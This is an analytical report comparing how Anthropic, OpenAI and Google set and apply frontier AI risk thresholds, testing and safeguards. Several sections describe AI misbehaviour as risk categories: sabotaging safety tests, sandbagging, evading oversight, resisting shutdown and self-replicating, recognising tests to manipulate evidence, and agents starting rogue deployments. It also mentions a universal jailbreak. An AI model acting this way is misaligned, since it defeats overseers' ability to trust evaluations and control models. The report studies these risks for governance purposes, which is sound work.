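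A company about to sell shares has a legal reason to disclose risks and a commercial reason to appear close to a breakthrough, so its mention of the threshold also calls for some caution. METR's separate measurements make it unlikely that the claim was only marketing, but they don't establish that the doubling will happen.

### Setting OpenAI and Google beside it

Anthropic's determination was about the pace of progress. A company could instead measure what share of research tasks its AI agents complete without help. In a hypothetical case, OpenAI's agents might complete 20 percent of the tasks researchers give them in spring and 40 percent in autumn.

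OpenAI's progress might not have doubled along with the success rate. If researchers gave agents only easy tasks, even a perfect success rate would save them little time. If one difficult step held up every project, completing all the other steps might not speed up the projects at all. And when an agent failed, someone might have to find the mistake and repeat the work. A higher success rate would show that agents were completing more of the tasks they received, but it would not place a model at High or Critical.

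To judge High, OpenAI would need to compare the agents' contribution with that of a capable mid-career engineer, using its researchers' 2024 conditions as the baseline. Agents can attempt many tasks at once and work overnight, so a 40 percent success rate may be less of a weakness for them than for such an engineer. For the lagging indicator of Critical, OpenAI would need to show how long each generation of improvement now takes and whether the faster pace has lasted several months, and task results would be mostly irrelevant.

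As of early December, there was no known public statement that a Gemini model had reached either of Google's research levels. This does not mean that Google's research was accelerating less than Anthropic's, because Google's acceleration level has no numerical threshold, and an expected doubling like the one Anthropic declared would not meet it until the acceleration had occurred. The most informative figures Google could publish would be its current pace of progress, the historical pace it uses for comparison, and its estimate of how much of the difference is due to AI.

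## Thresholds for misalignment and manipulation that have no clear counterpart

At least two of the three companies have comparable thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, but thresholds for misaligned AI and manipulation don't always have a clear counterpart.

| Risk | Anthropic: RSP 3.4, July 8, 2026 | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, Version 2, April 15, 2025 | Google: Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 17, 2026 |
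|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | Threshold for "high-stakes settings" | No threshold; four related research categories | Tracked Capability Level (TCL) for stealth and situational awareness |
| Harmful manipulation | | | Critical Capability Level (CCL), marked "exploratory" |

Anthropic and OpenAI both address manipulation in other documents, for different reasons, but a hurried reader will probably conclude from their identical empty cells that they ignore it or think it harmless. The filled cells in the row above are no easier to compare, because each company describes something different.

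### Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI

Anthropic's threshold requires that a system be heavily relied on, have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have a "moderate capacity" for subterfuge and for pursuing goals on its own. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

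Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside major AI companies, where a system could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Suppose a model helps run safety tests and drops the results that would have stopped a release. This harms nobody directly, but the company then releases a dangerous model that it believes is safe. Anthropic thinks the threshold may later also apply to systems in government.

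Despite its name, the threshold covers any system that could do the damage if something directed it toward that goal, even if the system shows no sign of misalignment. Evidence about whether a model tends to deceive or sabotage matters later, when a developer argues that the risk is acceptable.

Anthropic also rates how much of this risk remains with safeguards in place, so the rating can change while a system stays on the same side of the threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

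### Google's level and OpenAI's research categories

Google's TCL concerns situational awareness, the ability to discover and use relevant details of the model's deployment setting, and stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then assesses the remaining risk periodically, including the risk from using the model internally. If that risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working.

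Version 3.0 of Google's framework had separate CCLs for misalignment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the current version, merges misalignment with AI research. Its two research CCLs now mark the point at which misalignment could cause severe harm. A model that was excellent at evading oversight but mediocre at AI research would therefore reach only the TCL. The two abilities might not develop together, though Google could reply that a model needs research-level ability to do severe damage.

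OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no misalignment threshold, but four of its five research categories concern misalignment. Research categories cover abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. Those criteria require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and its harm to be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

| Research category | Ability or tendency | OpenAI's "potential response" |
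|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in any tracked area |
| Sandbagging | Performing differently on safety tests than in real use | Use tests that overcome this, or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability |
| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and committing crimes that add up to severe harm | Turn this into a tracked category |
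| Undermining Safeguards | Deceiving people or sabotaging the safeguards placed on the model | Require safeguards that withstand the behavior if the model is High or Critical in any tracked area |

OpenAI makes weaker commitments for its research categories than for its tracked categories. It measures tracked capabilities for each deployment that the framework covers and ties safeguards to their thresholds. For research categories, it promises to develop its threat models, improve its measurements and share summaries of its findings "where feasible".

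Two of the responses depend on a model's rating in another area. A model that could deceive its overseers but was below High in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement would trigger neither. This gap matters little for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI treats as High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity, but it could matter for a specialized model. The response to self-replication is to make it a tracked category, which would let OpenAI set thresholds and safeguards, but only after a model had shown the ability.

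*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only tracked category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI requires these safeguards for large-scale internal use at High. Events in August fitted this pattern. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's cyber results, neither of which was a finding under a research category, had added urgency to the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment during training.

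OpenAI's compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, does set three tiers for this risk, which it calls "loss of control". OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. At Tier 1, a model deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. At Tier 2, it does the work of a human expert and can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought. Google's level, which requires a model to get around only "basic" oversight, probably falls between the two. The match is loose because Tier 2 also requires expert-level work, while Google's level requires no particular professional skill.

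### Why a threshold based on use is hard to match

Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how a company uses a model, while Google's depends mainly on what the model can do. The same model can therefore cross Anthropic's threshold at one company but not at another. In the invented cases below, Companies A and B use the same model, which understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight.

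| Invented case | Anthropic's threshold | Google's TCL |
|---|---|---|
| Company A relies on the model to write its training code and test its successor | Crossed | Reached |
| Company B uses the same model to answer customers' questions, with no access to internal systems | Not crossed | Reached |
| Company C gives a clumsier model, which cannot evade basic oversight, the same role as in Company A | Probably not crossed | Not reached |

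Company A could get back under Anthropic's threshold within a day by withdrawing the model's access. It would still be over Google's, because the model would be just as stealthy. Company B could cross Anthropic's threshold just as quickly by giving its model a new role, and it might not think to run any tests because the model itself wouldn't be new.

The two thresholds also require different evidence. An outside tester with access to the model could measure its stealth. To judge reliance and access, the tester would need to know which systems the model can change, how much of the work people check, and who can stop the model. Those are facts about the company, and most are private. If a government buys the model, even the developer may not know them.

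The contrast between use and ability is only partial. Anthropic's threshold also requires some capacity for subterfuge, and whether a model can evade "basic oversight" depends on what oversight a company considers basic. But a regulator would need to know how the company uses the model to convert a result under one threshold into a result under the other.

### Google's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current wording, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions with people. These changes must also be reasonably likely to cause additional harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

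Part of this is testable. In March, Google DeepMind (2026) described studies that measure both efficacy (how well a model changes minds) and propensity (how often it tries to manipulate people). Researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to use no AI, a model with no explicit instruction to steer them, or a model with such an instruction. They then measure attitudes again, test whether behavior has changed, and debrief the participants.

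The group without AI suits Google's baseline well, but it is harder to infer "severe scale" from a study's results. If a model moved participants' views by a few points in an hour, Google would still have to estimate how long the effect lasts, how many people a manipulator could reach, and whether opposing messages would cancel it out. The threshold is therefore mainly outcome-based, like Google's cyber threshold, and the studies are only one input to judging whether a model has reached it.

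OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, five months before Google added its threshold. It had tracked the category since 2023. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the change, objects that persuasion did not even become a research category. OpenAI explained that the framework covers only severe harms and that persuasion does not fit its criteria, but it did not specify which criterion persuasion fails. A likely candidate is the requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable, because propaganda usually works slowly and a society can respond to it. Google kept its threshold, though it also considers the harm slow and cites its "lower velocity" as a reason not to require stricter security for models that cross the threshold.

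### Three reasons for a missing threshold

A developer may leave out a threshold because it thinks the risk is small, because another of its policies covers the risk, or because it does not yet know how to define one.

Insider misuse, such as an employee using a powerful model to plan an attack, is one risk that Google judges to be small. Google has no separate threshold for it and requires no extra safeguards against it. It believes that its existing controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, deal with the risk effectively "at this stage". That judgment is about today's staff, controls and models, so an official could ask to see the assessment behind it and ask when Google will repeat it. Anthropic is more worried about insiders, at least once AI research is automated. It recommends that developers then show that even employees with the highest access, including the chief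 executive, could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe.

Anthropic covers both manipulation and cyberattacks under a separate policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework. According to its Transparency Hub, the framework includes harmful manipulation and has a tiered system for evaluating models (Anthropic, 2026). When Anthropic announced the framework in December 2025, its summary listed sabotage and loss of control but not manipulation. By July 2026, the Hub listed all three.

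European rules help explain why companies' compliance documents cover risks that their voluntary frameworks leave out. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must always consider four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offense, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A company that signs the Code therefore has to write about manipulation even if its own framework doesn't cover it.

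OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes a heading for harmful manipulation among its risk tiers but defines no tiers under it, so it sets no threshold for that risk. OpenAI explains that it is in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for influence operations, which often become visible only when many accounts act together. But *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the Code also asks signatories for measurable tiers for each risk they identify, so a European official could reasonably ask OpenAI why it has none for manipulation.

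Google describes its work on manipulation in almost the same terms as OpenAI. Both companies call the field "nascent" or refer to its "nascency", call their approach exploratory, and warn that it may change substantially. Google still wrote a provisional threshold, while OpenAI left the space for one blank, so scientific uncertainty alone doesn't explain the difference.

A company can also give more than one reason for not setting a threshold. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says that persuasion fails its criteria and that other policies cover it, including its usage rules and the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In the later document, it says it cannot yet assess the risk well. A useful table would replace each blank with the company's stated reason, the document that contains it and the date, or with "no reason given" if the company offers none.

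### METR's assessment of four companies

Developers can be assessed in the same way even if their thresholds differ. In early 2026, METR used one procedure to assess the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) had proposed assessing each company as a whole and combining the results into public reports on the industry.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot, which covered February 16 to March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also shared private information about the models' abilities, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on what could be made public, and then wrote a joint report.

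METR examined whether each company's own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might attempt something harmful) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). Assessing opportunity requires facts about access and monitoring that a test of the model alone would miss.

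METR concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made one robust against a serious effort to find it and shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months as models improved, so the finding provides little evidence about models as capable as Astra.

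None of this required the companies to agree on a threshold. Meta is the clearest case, because its framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks in December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The framework had no threshold for misalignment, but METR could still assess Meta's agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of whole companies suit misalignment much better than assessments of single models at public release. The argument is persuasive, since a company may use an agent internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

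The pilot was less suited to comparing companies. Any participant could leave without public notice before approving the use of its private information, and each could redact or anonymize that information. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety, partly because its work depends on good relations with them. The joint conclusion therefore cannot show which company had the weakest monitoring. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 but had not listed a second joint report on its home page by December 5. The changes that would most help a regulator next time are publishing a separate result for each company and not letting any leave without public notice.

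## Comparing the evidence that counts as crossing a threshold

Two developers could use the same threshold wording and still disagree about whether a model has crossed it. One might test the model earlier, give it better tools, or require less evidence before deciding. A comparison therefore also has to cover how each developer tests its models and decides whether the results meet the threshold.

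| | Anthropic: RSP 3.4, July 8, 2026 | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, Version 2, April 15, 2025 | Google: Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it must assess | Every 3 to 6 months, and after some large jumps in ability or risk | Before releasing a frontier model, and after some internal or access changes | Before a new model's first external release, and after meaningful gains |
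| How it draws out ability | No set method | Highest settings, best available tools, a version that rarely refuses | Tools and extra computing time |
| Main evidence | Written argument | Automated tests, then expert study | Early warning tests, then closer examination |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Google |
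| Outside check | Required in some cases | "When available and feasible" | Aims to inform governments of some crossings (version 3.0) |

### When each company has to test

An evaluation trigger is an event or result that obliges a company to assess a model. Anthropic used to have two precise triggers. Under version 2.2 of its RSP, it had to run a full assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last model it had fully assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute counts both computing power and better algorithms.

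Anthropic's illustrative figure for normal progress is a ninefold gain in effective compute per year. At that pace, a fourfold gain takes about seven and a half months, so the old six-month trigger would usually apply first. If progress were twice as fast, at 81-fold per year, a fourfold gain would take less than four months, and the old compute trigger would apply first.

Anthropic's current policy relies mainly on scheduled reports. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and at the doubled pace a ninefold gain could occur between two reports six months apart. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. But the 30-day requirement applies only after Anthropic has judged that the risks are greater,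 and an assessment is supposed to inform that judgment. The requirement also leaves out biological and chemical weapons, so Anthropic could wait until the next regular report to cover an internal model with new abilities in that area.

OpenAI's framework ties assessments to deployments rather than to a fixed schedule. It covers any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes it. That includes agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance what AI can do. It also includes changes in access, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, so OpenAI may have to reassess a model that it hasn't retrained.

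Google may run capability tests whenever it finishes a training run, and uses them to decide whether a new version needs a full risk assessment. Under version 3.0 of its framework, Google's duty to reassess a model ended when it retired the model or deployed a more capable one. An older model can become more dangerous after its successor is deployed, because users build better tools for it. Anthropic's old six-month rule directly addressed this problem.

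### How hard each company tries

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability during testing. Suppose a model completes 35 percent of a set of hacking tasks as customers would use it, 45 percent after the developer removes its refusals, and 60 percent when it also gets better tools and more time. If the cutoff is 50 percent, only a company that takes all these steps will find that the model reaches it.

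OpenAI makes the most specific promises here. Besides the measures in the table, it says testers should fine-tune a model if OpenAI plans to release the weights, because attackers could do the same. Anthropic's version 2.2 likewise required tests on models without safety training and with at least basic fine-tuning. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises only "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, so readers have to check each Risk Report to learn what it did.

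OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because even a thorough test can miss abilities that someone draws out later. However, OpenAI wrote in its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". Maximum effort may well give the highest score available at the time of testing, but it is safer to treat that score as a lower bound in a comparison.

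### From preset tests to written arguments

Google uses its early warning tests only to decide which models to examine more closely, so two Gemini models could trigger the same alert and Google could still conclude that only one of them had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI also works in two stages, running automated tests first and then adding expert study where it needs more evidence. With Astra, the first stage moved quickly. OpenAI said on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical, based on expert assessments and on evaluations from "the past few days", but it did not reach a firm verdict until September 1.

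Anthropic has moved furthest from preset tests. Under version 2.2 of its policy, for example, it could rule out that a model had crossed its AI research thresholds by showing that the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Under the current policy, it makes its case in Risk Reports, which combine test results with evidence about the model's behavior, the safeguards and the ways harm could occur.

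Anthropic says it can't name the decisive tests in advance because AI is developing too rapidly. This is a fair point, since a test that looks hard when a company writes its policy may be easy for the next model. The drawback is that outsiders can't check an argument the way they can check a score against a marker. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It thinks the best remedy is for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate.

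### Which way doubt counts

Suppose two labs run the same trial on the same model, and both have set their threshold at a twofold improvement in performance. People with the model do 1.8 times as well as people without it, with an uncertainty interval of 1.3 to 2.5.

Both labs have read the data correctly, but they classify the model differently. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.5, a range too wide to either show the danger or rule it out. Lab A treats the model as above the threshold because it must rule the danger out, while Lab B treats it as below the threshold because it must show the danger.

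A larger trial would help, but perhaps less than expected. The table shows what would happen if the estimate stayed at 1.8 and the interval narrowed with the square root of the number of participants.

| Size of the trial | Interval | Lab A's verdict | Lab B's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the participants | 0.9 to 3.5 | Over | Not over |
| Original trial | 1.3 to 2.5 | Over | Not over |
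| Four times as many | 1.5 to 2.1 | Over | Not over |
| Ten times as many | 1.6 to just under 2.0 | Not over | Not over |

Lab A needs about ten times as many participants to clear the model, so it has a reason to pay for a good trial. Lab B has the opposite incentive, because a lab that has to prove danger can avoid a crossing by testing badly. For Lab B to declare a crossing, the estimate would have to reach about 2.8 in the original trial and nearly 4 in a trial with a quarter of the participants.

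Lab A's rule has a drawback too. If the true figure is 1.5, its customers face restrictions that the threshold doesn't call for. For weapons that could kill thousands of people, that is probably the better mistake, because the lab can lift a restriction later.

Version 2.2 of the RSP put Anthropic in Lab A's position. The main text of version 3.4 has no such general rule, and the AI research threshold is met if Anthropic determines that it is. Google's level for stealth and situational awareness works like Lab A's rule, since it applies when Google "cannot rule out" the danger. Even a single company can therefore handle uncertainty differently from one threshold to another.

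Anthropic's August finding on AI research, which was just under the threshold of 2, resembles the invented trial. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the private version of its Risk Report that its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". That wording would have been enough to count as a crossing under Lab A's rule.

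The same thing happened with METR's own estimate of 1.9, whose interval also included 2. On November 6, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days earlier, the company had told investors only that it might do so soon. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. This reading is reasonable if the best estimate determines whether the threshold was crossed and 1.9 counts as about double. A company in Lab B's position would have needed the whole interval to lie above 2.

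### What a precautionary designation reports

Lab A gave its model a precautionary designation, which means the company could not rule out that the model has the ability. That result depends partly on the company's tests. A confirmed designation means the company found that the model has the ability. A table with one column for "over the threshold" would not show this difference.

| Decision in 2026 | What the company reported |
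|---|---|
| Astra, cybersecurity, August 7 | It could not rule out Critical |
| Astra, cybersecurity, September 1 | It believed the model met Critical |
| GPT-6 Astra, biology, September | It treated the model as High as a precaution |
| Anthropic, AI research, November 10 | It had met the threshold, based partly on models it expected to build |

Astra's first two entries cover the same model, less than four weeks apart. The finding changed from "cannot rule out" to "meets", which OpenAI attributes to more evidence and additional evaluations, so the change does not show that Astra became more dangerous in August.

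The difference also matters when a company withdraws a designation. A company could withdraw a precautionary designation because a better test showed that the model was below the threshold, even though the model had not changed. Withdrawing a designation based on a confirmed ability would mean that the earlier evidence was wrong, or that the company had changed the model or the threshold.

Counting designations is misleading for the same reason. A cautious company with imprecise tests will designate more models than a careless one, and a regulator who held each designation against the company would discourage caution. It is better to record the basis of each verdict as "shown", "not ruled out", "ruled out" or "forecast", with the date.

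### What weakens the evidence

Saturation had already affected Anthropic's tests for automated research by August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded reading of Anthropic's report, notes that the company kept its rating for that risk at "low", but with noticeably less confidence.

Labs A and B differ more when a test is saturated. A near-perfect score can't rule out the dangerous capability, so Lab A must treat the model as having crossed the threshold. But if the test is easier than the dangerous task, the score doesn't prove that the model has the capability either, so Lab B can continue as before.

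Companies have good reasons to keep some tests secret. Published questions about weapons could help attackers, and a model trained on the answers will score higher than its real ability warrants. But secrecy prevents outsiders from repeating the tests, and they usually also lack access to the version of the model that rarely refuses.

Even with extensive access to a model, two honest testers could report different figures for it. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought. METR ran its own software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how it chose to score them. A published score should come with the scoring rules and, where the choice of rules matters, the results under the main alternatives.

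Outsiders can also end up testing something other than the released product. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. Tests of capability thresholds face the same difficulty, although this example concerns safeguards.

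**Models that recognize tests.** A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or deliberately do worse on a dangerous task. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't guarantee it will always be able to show its models won't commit sabotage, partly because models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

When a model recognizes that it is being tested, the effect on the evidence depends on what the test measures. A model that breaks into a well-protected network has shown that it can, even if it knew about the test. If it fails, it may have lacked the ability or held back. Recognition therefore weakens evidence that a model is below a capability threshold much more than evidence that it is above one. It weakens tests of a model's tendencies more than tests of its capabilities, because a deceptive model would also behave well under observation.

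A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also spoil a comparison between companies. Two models might each behave well in 98 of 100 tests for sabotage, but one mentions that it might be in a test in 5 of them and the other in 90. The second model's score is much weaker evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching. Even the first model's score isn't fully reliable, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down. Companies should at least publish how often a model voiced such suspicions next to its score.

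The risk that AI systems will manipulate evidence grows as they do more of the safety work. Once research is largely automated, Anthropic recommends that developers consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. A company that uses one model to test another has to consider whether either model manipulated the results.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In March, METR (2026) examined the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, using its own measurements and non-public evidence from Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, was more critical. Anthropic had argued in February that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion, though the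 risk could still have been very low.

Anthropic published its next report on August 14. METR's *Updates* page lists a review of the section on misalignment on October 20 and a review of the section on automated research on November 5. The second review came 83 days after the report and almost four months after July 15, the date of the models the report covered. At twice the normal pace, more than seven months of normal progress would occur in that time. A review this late can improve the next report but can do little to inform decisions about the models it covers.

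Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a report both covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The Trust had not asked for one in August, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the AI research threshold. Anthropic based its November determination on its overall pace and on future models, so it is unclear whether any current model meets that definition. The next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, should settle this.

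Where the requirement applies, reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive the report with only legally necessary redactions. They can publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. But a negative review doesn't oblige Anthropic to change its decision.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would begin assessing its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had made the case for this in September. Outside testers mostly see a model through an external interface before release, but many risks depend on how a developer uses and controls its models internally.

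| Assessor | Length | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, six people | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls |
| Transluce | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. The two projects address the weaknesses above. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to check whether OpenAI's tests can bring out subversion and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the tests themselves, which scores alone can't provide.

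The access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. If an employee without advance approval approaches Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

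Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge. The restriction on conversations seems to be the most serious limit, because employees are often the ones who know which tests were not run.

OpenAI can remove confidential information before the assessors publish. It had also asked for time to fix problems first, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less so for a finding that a model's rating is wrong. But Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That is an improvement on METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR could not publish without approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams.

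OpenAI has no threshold for misalignment, so the announced work on alignment won't by itself give regulators an independent assessment of whether a model is High or Critical. Even if Apollo Research found a model sabotaging its successor's training, that finding would not count as crossing a threshold in the Preparedness Framework. It could still show that OpenAI's tests miss things, which would give a regulator reason to doubt the classifications based on those tests.

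## Comparing what each lab must do after a crossing

The lower thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are among the most similar across the three companies, but the companies do not commit to the same protection when a model crosses them. In the tables below, "firm" means a company has committed to a measure, "goal" means it is aiming for the measure but may miss it, and "recommendation" means it favors the measure without promising it.

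| After a crossing | Anthropic: CB-1 (RSP 3.4, July 8, 2026) | OpenAI: High (Version 2, April 15, 2025) | Google: CBRN CCL (3.1, April 17, 2026, unless noted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against misuse | Firm: at least as robust as its existing safeguards | Firm: "High standard" safeguards before external deployment | Firm: safeguards before external release |
| Security of model weights | Firm: keep or improve current controls; no SL given | Firm: a list of controls; no SL given | Recommendation: SL2 (version 3.0) |
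| Limits on internal use | None specific to this threshold | Security controls only | No misuse safeguards required |
| Duty to stop | None | Firm: no deployment until safeguards are sufficient | Firm: no external release until Google accepts the remaining risk |

Anthropic's promise on misuse is the easiest to check because it has a fixed reference point. Anthropic will keep its filters at least as robust as its first set, the Constitutional Classifiers, and maintain the rest of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the package of safeguards it first applied to Claude Opus 4. But a filter that stopped most attackers in 2025 may stop fewer in 2027. Anthropic expects its protections to keep working, though it says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

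OpenAI instead promises a result. Its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI can support that claim by showing that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. This standard can rise as attackers improve, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the safeguard sections mostly don't specify how sure OpenAI must be, so they commit it to little. One team might approve a release when it is 80 percent sure the safeguards are sufficient, while another might require 99 percent.

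Only Google attaches a RAND security level for model weights to this kind of crossing. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, recommended SL2, which is meant to stop professional but opportunistic hackers, for the CBRN and cyber thresholds. According to the headline of Rijo's September 2026 article, Google is raising security to "level 2+", so the current level is probably somewhat higher.

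OpenAI lists controls such as multi-factor authentication, tightly limited access, staff on call around the clock and independent audits. It aligns them with general standards such as ISO 27001. Those standards describe good security practice but not how strong an attacker a company can withstand, so converting the list into a security level would require inspecting OpenAI's systems.

Anthropic's policy doesn't assign ASL-3 a RAND level either. Since May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard has excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised employees from the threats it covers. Anthropic reasoned that the lower weapons threshold concerns many people using an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft.

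OpenAI's High threshold and Google's CCL for cyberattacks describe similar harms, and the companies' requirements differ most for internal use. OpenAI requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment, while Google requires no misuse safeguards for internal use. The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in OpenAI's rule because it happened during an internal test, which isn't obviously a "large-scale internal deployment". Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do.

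### After a crossing in AI research

The thresholds for automated AI research lead to the widest range of consequences.

| After a crossing | Anthropic | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against misuse | Goal: find jailbreaks better than bug bounty participants do. Recommendation: no significant help even for top states | None listed | Firm, but with no published standard | Firm: review before external release |
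| Security of model weights | Goal: ambitious security research. Recommendation: roughly SL4 | Firm: the High controls | Firm, but with no published standard | Recommendation: SL3 for acceleration, SL4 for automation |
| Limits on internal use | Goal: log and analyze all critical AI development. Recommendation: controls on every insider | None listed | Firm: safeguards during development | Firm: review before large-scale internal use |
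| Duty to stop | Firm, but only in two situations that depend on competitors | Firm: no deployment until safeguards are sufficient | Firm: halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | External release and large-scale internal use wait for the review |

OpenAI has the strongest duty on paper. All three of its Critical thresholds require it to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. This duty is weakened because OpenAI itself sets the standard for ending the halt, and Version 2 of its framework gives examples of that standard only for High thresholds.

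Anthropic's policy introduces the company's plans with "We will", but according to a footnote, the column listing them only summarizes commitments from other parts of the policy and related documents. One of those documents, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, contains what Anthropic calls public goals and "not hard commitments". The company says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. Missing a goal would therefore embarrass Anthropic but not oblige it to stop training.

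### Anthropic's company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic's plans for itself can fall well short of what it recommends for the whole industry, as they do for CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and share policy ideas with governments. It recommends that the industry also protect against theft by well-resourced attackers, which it thinks would probably require security around SL4. Anthropic could therefore cross CB-2, have weaker security than it believes is needed, and still comply with its policy.

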